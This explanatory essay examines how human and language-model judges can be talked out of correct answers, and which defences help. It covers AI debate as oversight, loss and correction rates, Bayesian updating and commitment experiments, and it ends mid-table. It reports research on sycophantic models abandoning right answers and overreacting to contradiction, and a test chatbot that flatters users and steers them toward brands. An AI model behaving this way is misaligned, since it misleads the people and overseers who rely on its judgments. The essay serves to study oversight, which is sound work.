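# How judges can avoid being argued out of correct answers

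## The problem, and how to tell whether a defence works

People often settle a question by appointing a judge, who hears arguments or advice and then gives the final answer. The judge may be a doctor who sees a computer's suggestion, a magistrate, or a language model that grades another model's work. Arguments can correct a judge's mistakes, but they can also lead a judge who would have answered correctly alone to give a wrong answer. Researchers have tried several defences against this. A judge can record an answer before hearing anyone, weigh each argument against their own confidence, follow an instruction to be sceptical, or demand evidence that they can check. Developers can also train a model judge to keep right answers and give up wrong ones. Each defence risks making the judge harder to talk out of wrong answers as well as right ones.

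The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the product, so these figures measure how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how real software performs. Part of the gap may also come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. Separating the two effects requires the judge's unassisted accuracy, the share of questions the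 judge gets right with no argument or advice.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

The same problem arises when people try to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. They hoped each debater would expose the other's errors, so that the judge could reach correct answers the judge could not reach alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. Experimenters commonly have the consultant argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, so that the judge cannot do well just by agreeing.

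Consultancy is easy to beat, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more informative test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-option questions and language models in every role. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than alone, though a judge that could read the article did better still. On questions of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nobody held hidden information, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

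Those models are old now, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still found a loss in one small model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates, while human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

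### Counting what arguments take and what they give

A change in accuracy is the difference between two flows, and to see them one has to follow individual answers. The first answer is the one the judge gives, or would give, before seeing any argument or advice. The loss rate, *k*, is the share of correct first answers that the judge abandons for a wrong one; some papers call it the cave rate. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong first answers that the judge replaces with the right one. If *a* is the unassisted accuracy, then out of all questions a fraction *ak* goes from right to wrong and a fraction (1 − *a*)*c* goes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is

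Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Setting Δ to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy,

*a*\* = *c* / (*c* + *k*).

Hearing the arguments lowers a judge's accuracy if their unassisted accuracy is above *a*\* and raises it if it is below. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) states this rule for experiments in which a user merely doubts a language model's answer, but the rule is simple arithmetic and also applies to debate, consultancy or a colleague's advice.

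Suppose a judge has an unassisted accuracy of 80%, a loss rate of 15% and a correction rate of 40%. Over 100 questions, after hearing the arguments, the judge abandons 12 of its 80 right answers and corrects 8 of its 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 76%. One defence cuts the loss rate to 5% but also lowers the correction rate to 10%. The judge then abandons 4 right answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 78%, which is still worse than hearing no arguments. A second defence also cuts the loss rate to 5% but lowers the correction rate only to 30%. The judge then abandons 4 right answers and corrects 6 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 82%. The two defences differ by 4 points of accuracy, but they would look equal if only the loss rate were measured.

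| Judge | Loss rate | Correction rate | Final accuracy, starting from 80% | Final accuracy, starting from 50% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15% | 40% | 76% | 62.5% | 73% |
| Blanket resistance | 5% | 10% | 78% | 52.5% | 67% |
| Selective resistance | 5% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% | 86% |
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% | none |

The relative weight of the two kinds of error depends on the judge's starting accuracy. At 80%, right first answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so cutting the loss rate by one point is worth giving up as many as four points of correction rate. That is why blanket resistance beats no defence in the first accuracy column, though ignoring everybody would do better still. At 50% the trade is one for one, and the same blanket resistance loses ten points. The second accuracy column assumes that the two rates stay the same as the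 questions get harder, which real ones probably would not. Blanket resistance also lowers the break-even accuracy, even though it reduces the damage at 80%. The break-even figure gives only the direction of the effect, so a study has to report both rates and the unassisted accuracy to show how much a defence helps.

Asking people for their first answer before they see the arguments is commitment, one of the defences under test, and it may change what they do next. Giving the questions to a second group who see no arguments avoids this, but shows only the net change in accuracy, not how many answers changed in each direction. With a language model, unlike a person, an experimenter can obtain a first answer and then ask the question again with that answer removed from the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming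 and colleagues, 2025) used this method. It also included a condition in which the model saw neither its earlier answer nor any advice, because a model asked the same question twice will sometimes change its answer by chance. Without this control, an experimenter would count those changes as persuasion.

### When a judge ought to switch

The accounting shows whether switching helped over a whole set of questions. For a single question there is a standard too, and it comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge is 80% confident in one of them. An adviser who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the judge's, picks the other. With *p* for the judge's confidence and *q* for the adviser's accuracy, the judge's revised confidence in the first answer should be

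(1 − *q*)*p* / [(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

So the judge should become much less confident but keep the answer. The judge's revised confidence falls below one half only when *q* is greater than *p*, so the judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the judge's original confidence. If the same adviser had agreed, the judge's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

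Kumaran and colleagues told models how accurate a fictitious adviser was, then compared how much the advice shifted the models' confidence with the shift this formula warrants. Advice that contradicted a model's answer shifted its confidence more than twice as much as it should have.

The standard requires calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often one is right. A judge who reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will wrongly stand firm against an adviser who is right 70% of the time. One known source of such error is choice-supportive bias, in which a judge becomes more confident in an answer merely because it has already given it. Independence also matters, because a judge and adviser who learned from the same sources will tend to share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

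Advocates are a harder case than advisers. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer in half of all sessions counts as 50% accurate in the formula, and setting *q* = 0.5 leaves the judge's confidence unchanged, so the consultant's support for an answer is not evidence for it. The same holds for both sides in a debate, where each answer has its own advocate. Only the content of the arguments should therefore move the judge. An argument's strength as evidence is the probability of meeting so good an argument if its conclusion were true, divided by the probability if it were false. To overturn 80% confidence, which is odds of four to one, this ratio must exceed four. An advocate skilled enough to make an equally good case for either side produces arguments with a ratio near one, however convincing they feel, so a judge can be persuaded by them while learning almost nothing about which answer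 is correct.

Following the standard does not bring the loss rate to zero. A well-calibrated judge might be 95% confident on half of the questions and 65% confident on the other half, again with an unassisted accuracy of 80% and the same 70% adviser. The judge should ignore the adviser on the first half and defer on the second, which raises accuracy to 82.5%, compared with 80% for never deferring and 70% for always deferring. Because the adviser is sometimes wrong on the uncertain half, the judge still abandons about 12% of all correct first answers. Deferring on that half also produces a correction rate of about 61%.

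A falling loss rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a judge has become more resistant to bad arguments. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only when a claim's influence exceeds the model's confidence in that answer, so the rate of changed answers mixes the two. They measured both as log-odds in 13 versions of open models. In these units, the 80% judge starts with a lead of ln 4, about 1.39, for the first answer, and the 70% adviser warrants a push of ln(7/3), about 0.85, which is too small to overturn that lead. If training makes a model more confident in all its answers, it starts with a larger lead and switches less often, from wrong answers as well as right ones, even if a baseless claim pushes it as far as before.

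### Acceptance threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, can show whether a judge has become more discerning or just harder to persuade. The theory assumes that true claims seem more convincing to the judge on average, but that some false claims seem more convincing than some true ones. The judge accepts any claim that seems convincing enough to pass an acceptance threshold, whether or not it is true. Discrimination is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the theory treats it as separate from the threshold.

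Two proportions are enough to compute both parts: *H*, the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and *F*, the share of false claims that the judge accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Discrimination is then

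*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

and the threshold is

*t* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

(The threshold is *t* here, rather than the usual *c*, because *c* already stands for the correction rate.) A *d*′ of zero means the judge cannot tell true from false. A judge with a negative *t* leans towards accepting, and one with a positive *t* leans towards rejecting.

In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, *H* is 93.3% and *F* is 30.9%, which gives a *d*′ of 2 and a *t* of −0.5. If this lenient judge becomes stricter by raising the threshold one standard deviation, with nothing else changed, the judge accepts only 6.7% of false claims but also only 69.1% of true ones. *d*′ is still 2. If true and false claims are equally common, accuracy stays at 81%, because the drop in false claims accepted is matched by an equal rise in true claims rejected. Real jurors behave similarly. Stanislaw and Todorov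 cite analyses in which the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent defendants.

The formulas also apply to the defences in the table if every opposing argument is treated as a claim that the judge's first answer is wrong. On a two-option question, the correction rate is then *H* and the loss rate is *F*. The undefended judge has a *d*′ of 0.78. Blanket resistance lowers it to 0.36, making the judge less discerning as well as stricter, while selective resistance raises it to 1.12. If the undefended judge raised its threshold until the loss rate fell to 5%, with discrimination unchanged, the correction rate would be about 19% and accuracy would be almost exactly the 80% that the judge had without listening to the arguments. Even the best possible threshold would add only about half a point to that, so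 nearly all of any worthwhile improvement for this judge must come from better discrimination.

These calculations assume that convincingness follows a normal curve with the same spread for true and false claims. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test this assumption, that the equal spread is often doubtful, and that where it fails, *d*′ will change with the threshold. First answers call for particular caution because the questions a judge first got wrong are likely to be harder. Graded verdicts, such as ratings of certainty, can test the assumption properly.

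Model judges show the pattern in practice. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. Ordinary, plausible-sounding explanations lowered that figure by about 13 points and lowered the rejection rate for right answers by about 11 points. The judges' threshold moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the kind of explanation, while average discrimination showed no clear change. Explanations taken from a different question pushed every judge towards rejection, so the judges were reacting to support for the answer and not just to the presence of text. Overall accuracy fell by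 less than two points, because the extra right answers accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. The set-up resembles consultancy without the questioning. The size of the shift may not carry over to debate, since no opponent spoke against the proposed answer, but in debate too a steady accuracy figure can hide a large change in the judge's behaviour.

False claims can be as fluent as true ones, so to tell them apart better, the judge needs something that only true claims have. The most direct candidate is checkable evidence, meaning a claim the judge can test without trusting whoever made it, such as a quotation, a counterexample or a calculation.

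### Why the judge must stay open to persuasion

A judge who never switches answers cannot be argued out of a correct one, and this policy may even be sensible for a judge who is right 95% of the time. But such a judge is only as accurate after the debate as before it, however good the arguments are. Debate is meant to help with questions on which the unassisted judge is unreliable. When Kenton and colleagues hid the article from their judges, anything a judge could gain came through the debaters, so a judge who never switched would have gained nothing.

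Courts have long faced this tension. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) starts from the old legal rule that a decision-maker must hear the other side. Modern lawyers treat the rule as a matter of fairness to the parties, but in its classical form it also reflected the idea that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. On either reading, letting the parties speak is not enough. A judge who has already reached a conclusion cannot give a fair hearing, so each side must have a real chance of changing the judge's mind. But the decision must also be the judge's own, and a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last or best has let the advocates decide. Suttle and Lillis call these two failures "stubbornness" and "floppiness", terms they borrow from the legal scholar Amaya.

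Loss and correction rates can be measured only when the right answers are known. Suttle and Lillis wanted to test language models on hard legal questions, so they used 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, which meant there was no agreed right answer. They instead measured how much a model's verdict depended on whether a stronger or weaker advocate had written each side's arguments. Strong dependence is a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because better advocates may win by being more persuasive or by finding better legal arguments.

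## Recording an answer first: experiments with people

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw each image together with its supposed AI rating. With commitment, the judge first studies the question alone and records an answer, then sees the advice or arguments and decides again. The advice is the same, and the judge can still follow it.

Some forensic scientists already work this way, and call the procedure linear sequential unmasking. Before comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, an examiner documents the crime-scene print without having seen the suspect's. Otherwise the examiner might see features of the suspect's print in a smudge.

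Public agencies that use AI tend to show officials the system's assessment first and then have them confirm or change it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). One such system, RisCanvi, predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials never have to state their own view, so nobody can tell how often it would have differed from the system's.

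### Why it might help and why it might harm

The main argument for commitment is that it keeps the judge's opinion independent of the advice. People who see a number or a verdict first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A judge who has anchored on the advice may also count it twice. Suppose a judge working alone would be 60% confident in answer A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks B. By the formula given earlier, the judge should end up 61% confident in B. But if reading the advice first has already moved the judge to an even split, and the judge then weighs the advice as though it were new, the judge will end up 70% confident in B.

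Recording an answer first also makes disagreement visible. A radiologist who has written "benign" and then reads "malignant" knows that one of the two is wrong and has a reason to look again. If they had read "malignant" first, they might never have noticed that they would have disagreed. If the second look turns up something useful, the judge gets better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the extra effort goes to the cases where somebody has made a mistake.

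A recorded answer is also harder to abandon, since changing it means admitting an error. This protects wrong answers as well as right ones. The effect is like raising the acceptance threshold, which does little for accuracy on its own.

The main danger is that judges will cling to wrong first answers, and choice-supportive bias would make this worse. The judge in the earlier example is 95% confident on half the questions and 65% confident on the rest, and reaches 82.5% accuracy by deferring on the uncertain half to an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If recording an answer raised the judge's confidence on that half to 75% without changing how often the judge was right, the judge would never defer, and overall accuracy would be 80%.

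The effort people put into a first answer also matters. They may defend an answer if they worked hard on it and consider the task finished. If they know they will get a second chance, they may offer only a rough guess, which is easy to give up but hardly worth recording.

There is some evidence that professionals favour advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. This preference is reasonable up to a point, because if a judge is usually right, an adviser who agrees is more likely to be right than one who doesn't. It is a bias only when it is stronger than the judge's record justifies, and a higher acceptance rate alone cannot show that.

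Refusing good advice can lead to mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors had to decide what to ask the model as well as whether to believe it, so stubbornness may explain only part of the gap between their scores and the model's. Still, a defence that made these doctors more attached to their own diagnoses would have made them more likely to reject advice that was usually right.

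### How far people move after answering

Most laboratory research on advice uses commitment as a matter of routine. A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise. Psychologists measure the influence of the advice by its weight:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 400 kilometres, sees an estimate of 500 and settles on 440 has given the advice a weight of 40%. In pooled results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, the average weight was 39%. People gave a weight of 48% to advisers described as good, but gave only slightly less weight to those described as poor (32%) than to those described in neutral terms (37%).

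If the two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the advice is 50%, which halves the expected squared error. Psychologists therefore say that people usually give advice too little weight. This adds little error if everybody moves part of the way. With weight *w*, the expected squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² times the original, so a weight of 39% leaves 52%, compared with 50% at best. But the average weight would also be 39% if 39% of people adopted the advice outright and the other 61% ignored it. Each person would then end up with one of the two original estimates, and the expected error would not fall at all. Real participants show a mix of both patterns.

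These weights do not translate into loss and correction rates, because a judge who must choose between two answers cannot move part of the way. Every participant recorded an estimate before seeing the advice, so the weights show that people can still be influenced a good deal after committing to an answer. They cannot show what difference committing makes, which would require an experiment in which some people answer first and others see the advice first.

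### Judgment first or advice first

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies of this kind. Some participants formed their own judgment, saw advice and could then revise. Others saw the advice before forming any opinion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments, in which people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph. In one, 605 participants could earn a small bonus by coming within three years of the truth. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's guess, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it tended to be accurate.

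People who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates near it than people who had guessed first, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. They used the advice as a starting point and then moved away, guessing somewhat higher or lower, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. They were also less confident in the advice. Another of the studies found that people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

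People who guessed first, by contrast, gained confidence in the advice and followed it when it was close to their own guess. When it was far from their guess, they lost confidence in it and tended to ignore it.

An experiment with 1,232 participants tested whether guessing before seeing advice affected accuracy, and this time some of the advice was bad. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs, and might be told that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw the advice before the photograph anchored on it even when it was wildly wrong, which made them less accurate. When the advice was good, they also lost accuracy by adjusting away from it. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, and both groups did better than people who had no advice.

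This is good evidence for committing to an answer first, because judges who did so resisted bad advice and also made better use of good advice. They resisted by giving less weight to advice that was far from their own guess. That works when the guess is roughly right, which is likely with ages, since most adults can tell a man of 40 from a man of 20. But judges in debates may often be badly wrong, and the same habit would then lead them to discount the right answer because it is far from their own. The advice in these experiments was also a bare number that nobody argued for, and numerical estimates can't be sorted into correct answers lost and wrong answers corrected.

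Agudo and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial decisions. Participants estimated the probability that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again, with help from an algorithm that was sometimes wrong. Those who gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards were the most accurate, ahead of both those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it.

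### When the first answer is right and the judge drops it

Agudo and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging. In the first, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases, about a homicide, threats and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

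One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and only the rating that fitted the witness evidence counted as correct.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first answered correctly before seeing the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. So the wrong rating did affect people's own judgments, and judging first avoided that. But the advantage largely disappeared once the judge-first group saw the wrong rating. Only 43.2% of them then answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the other group when they confirmed or changed the rating. That last difference could easily be chance.

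Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards. At least 17 of the 49 therefore abandoned a correct answer they had just recorded, a loss rate of at least about 35%. The true rate would be higher if anyone switched from a wrong answer to the correct one. The researchers did not report how this group's answers changed after correct ratings, so the experiment gives no correction rate.

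Only 10 of these 74 people adopted the AI's verdict. The other 32 who ended up wrong must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. Wrong advice mostly left them undecided between the witnesses and the AI. If they had to choose between two answers, some would presumably have returned to their first answer, so the loss rate in such a procedure could be lower.

Three cases are very few, and a three-point scale is crude. The second experiment used nine cases and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements and let participants give their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence in those cases, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had already seen the AI's rating put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages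 were 80 and 71. As before, wrong advice influenced the judgments of those who saw it first, but the difference did not last. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of the judge-first group got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the other group at the equivalent step.

The evidence in these cases was deliberately one-sided, so a judge only had to trust the witnesses to answer correctly. Many people still abandoned the correct answer after recording it. This is a harder test of commitment than guessing ages, because it compares answers that people gave while the wrong advice was in front of them. Unlike in a debate, there was no opponent to point to the witness statements.

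### Designs that force people to think

Recording an answer first is one of several techniques called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Others include checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people seldom examine each piece of AI advice and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. An explanation may strengthen that impression even if its reasoning is unsound. If so, better explanations will not help much until something makes people read them.

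The researchers tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

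Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also included a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs changed when or whether participants saw the same suggestion and explanation. In "on demand", participants saw them only if they clicked a button. In "update", participants made their own decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, which is commitment as defined here. In "wait", a message first told participants for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, to give them time to form a view.

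The table gives the percentage of decisions in which participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The researchers reported the figures for wrong suggestions and for all meals. The row for right suggestions is a rough calculation from those two, given that the AI was right on three meals out of four.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
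| AI suggestion right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Overreliance, which Buçinca and colleagues define as agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, fell from 64% with the plain designs to 48% with the forcing ones. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. If the groups were otherwise alike, people given wrong advice in the plain designs would have lost at least 84% of the right answers they would have given alone, since they could have kept at most 8 of every 49. With forcing, they would still have lost at least 45%.

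Yet accuracy over all meals hardly changed, although the researchers had predicted that forcing would raise it. Forcing added 19 points where the AI was wrong, but by the rough calculation it took away about 5 points where the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The calculation combines averages from separate statistical models, and a 5-point difference could be noise. Forcing would have helped more if the AI had been wrong more often, or if people had been more accurate without its help.

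The experiment also leaves open whether recording an answer matters. The three forcing designs did not differ clearly, and only one of them had people record an answer. Perhaps all three work by giving people time to think before the advice arrives, in which case a delay would work as well. Or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. Participants could also partly check the advice by looking at the picture for an ingredient the AI had missed, whereas a debate judge has no similar way to check many of the arguments.

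### Who makes the effort

Forcing designs require extra effort, which people do not always welcome. Participants rated them as more complex than the plain designs, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also gave them slightly lower average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Participants liked working without any AI least, so their objection to the forcing designs was mild. Riva, an interviewee in the Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort because the stakes are high, while ordinary consumers will abandon systems that require it.

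Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helps everyone equally. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into high and low groups at the midpoint. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and might widen the gap between the two groups.

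The study's other results make the gap look smaller. Forcing raised accuracy in choosing the right ingredient alone from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among those low in it. Under the plain designs, people high in the trait had also been more likely to follow wrong advice (77% against 50%), while those low in it made more mistakes of their own. Although the people high in need for cognition enjoy thinking and gained at least as much from forcing, they reported less trust in the forcing designs and less wish to use them.

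More recent experiments give less reason for confidence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) in which 373 participants used biased AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

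Time to think helps judges who know enough to use it, which may explain why forcing helped with meals and not with psychiatric risk. Anyone who looks at a plate for long enough can find the rice, but predicting violence is hard even with careful thought, and a biased recommendation may look no different from a sound one. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that gaps in doctors' knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as mental shortcuts do, and that attempts to correct the shortcuts alone have had inconsistent results.

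Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether forcing helps people resist deliberate manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted particular brands or used other tricks to steer them. For some participants, a browser tool displayed a warning when it detected a trick, and for others it also required a written response. Participants without the tool followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those who saw plain warnings and 63.0% for those who had to respond. The last figure did not differ clearly from either of the other two.

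So the extra effort brought no visible benefit and may have weakened the warning. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Participants also did not record a choice before the chatbot began to steer them, so this is evidence about forced reflection, not commitment. The tasks had no right answers, and the experiment measured nothing equivalent to a loss or a correction.

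### What the first answer rests on

Recording an answer first can protect a judge only to the extent that the judge had good reasons for it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, answered again, read the other source and answered a third time.

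Everybody had therefore recorded an opinion before seeing either source, but the source they saw next still had a lasting effect. AI summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after, while reviews had a similar influence in either position. The recorded opinions were based on a seller's description, which gives little reason to hold a firm view, and they did not stop the next source from becoming the anchor. The opinions were about taste rather than fact, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone was misled. But a judge who skims a difficult question and writes down a guess is in much the same position, and might still lean towards whichever side speaks first in a debate.

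It also matters who else sees the first answer. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think a question through before seeking advice are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask. The adviser then anchors on that view, which makes the advice less independent and so less useful. A doctor who says "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" gets a less useful second opinion than one who just hands over the X-ray. A judge can avoid this by keeping the recorded answer private until the advice has arrived. Privacy also prevents a debater from aiming every argument at the judge's first answer.

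Agudo and colleagues propose a more radical change, because participants judging their criminal cases abandoned correct answers even after recording them. The researchers suggest that the human decide first and the AI then check the decision and warn of possible mistakes, rather than the human reviewing the AI's verdict. An independent auditor or committee, not the original judge, would settle any disagreement. The human's answer, right or wrong, would stay on the record whatever the AI's response, but the auditor could still side with the wrong party. The researchers have not tested this arrangement, so nobody knows whether auditors would choose better than the original judges.

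## Recording an answer first: experiments with language models

People remember the answers they record, but a language model has only the text it receives. Its first answer can stay in the text it reads before giving its final answer, as in an ordinary chat, or the program running the model can store that answer elsewhere and leave it out of the text. An answer stored elsewhere lets people see whether the model changed its answer, but it cannot influence the model.

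Kumaran and colleagues compared the two forms in a 2025 preprint, the source of the figures here, and later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They asked a model two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt repeated the question and reported advice from another language model, which the researchers had made up. They gave this adviser one of six accuracies, from 50% to 100%, and had it agree with the first answer, disagree, or offer no answer. Half of the prompts showed the model its first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

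On average, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser agreed or gave no advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. With its answer hidden and no advice, it changed roughly 12% of its answers (calculated from the averages), which reflects chance and small differences between the prompts.

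Leaving the first answer in view cut switching by more than half when the adviser disagreed, while storing it out of sight gave no such protection. These rates don't measure how often Gemma gave up a correct answer, because the researchers did not report switching separately for right and wrong first answers. The opposing adviser always named the option Gemma had not picked, whatever the adviser's stated accuracy. Since Gemma gets about 76% of such questions right, that adviser would really be right about 24% of the time.

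### Two errors that partly cancel

The researchers also compared Gemma's confidence with the Bayesian standard. They rescaled the probabilities the model assigned to the two options to match its accuracy on other questions. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Agreeing advice moved it only 1.10 times as far, so Gemma overreacted almost entirely to disagreement.

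By that standard, an adviser who is right half the time should never change a judge's answer. When Gemma was not shown its first answer, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless it was at least 77% confident in its own. For advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, it needed to be 92% and 96% confident, respectively, to keep its answer. If Gemma was 90% confident and an adviser who was right 70% of the time disagreed, its first answer would still have a 79% chance of being right, but Gemma would usually abandon it.

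Seeing its first answer pushed Gemma the other way, raising its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points on average, though the answer contained no new information about latitudes. This is choice-supportive bias, and it is clearest when there is no advice. The researchers measured the average gap between the model's final confidence and the ideal, with positive scores indicating overconfidence. Without advice, the score was 0.001 when the answer was hidden and +0.210 when it was visible. With opposing advice, the scores were −0.300 and +0.086 respectively.

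Under opposing advice, a visible first answer replaces severe underconfidence with mild overconfidence. But Gemma was still overreacting to the advice. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, the researchers found that opposing advice moved its confidence twice as far as it should have. The boost and the overreaction happened to be similar in size, so they mostly offset each other. The protection is partly accidental, and a judge who meets weaker opposition could be left overconfident.

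The errors cancel better in some models than in others. The table gives results under opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues used harder latitude questions for the OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and could not obtain o1-preview's confidence.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Confidence score, hidden | Confidence score, visible |
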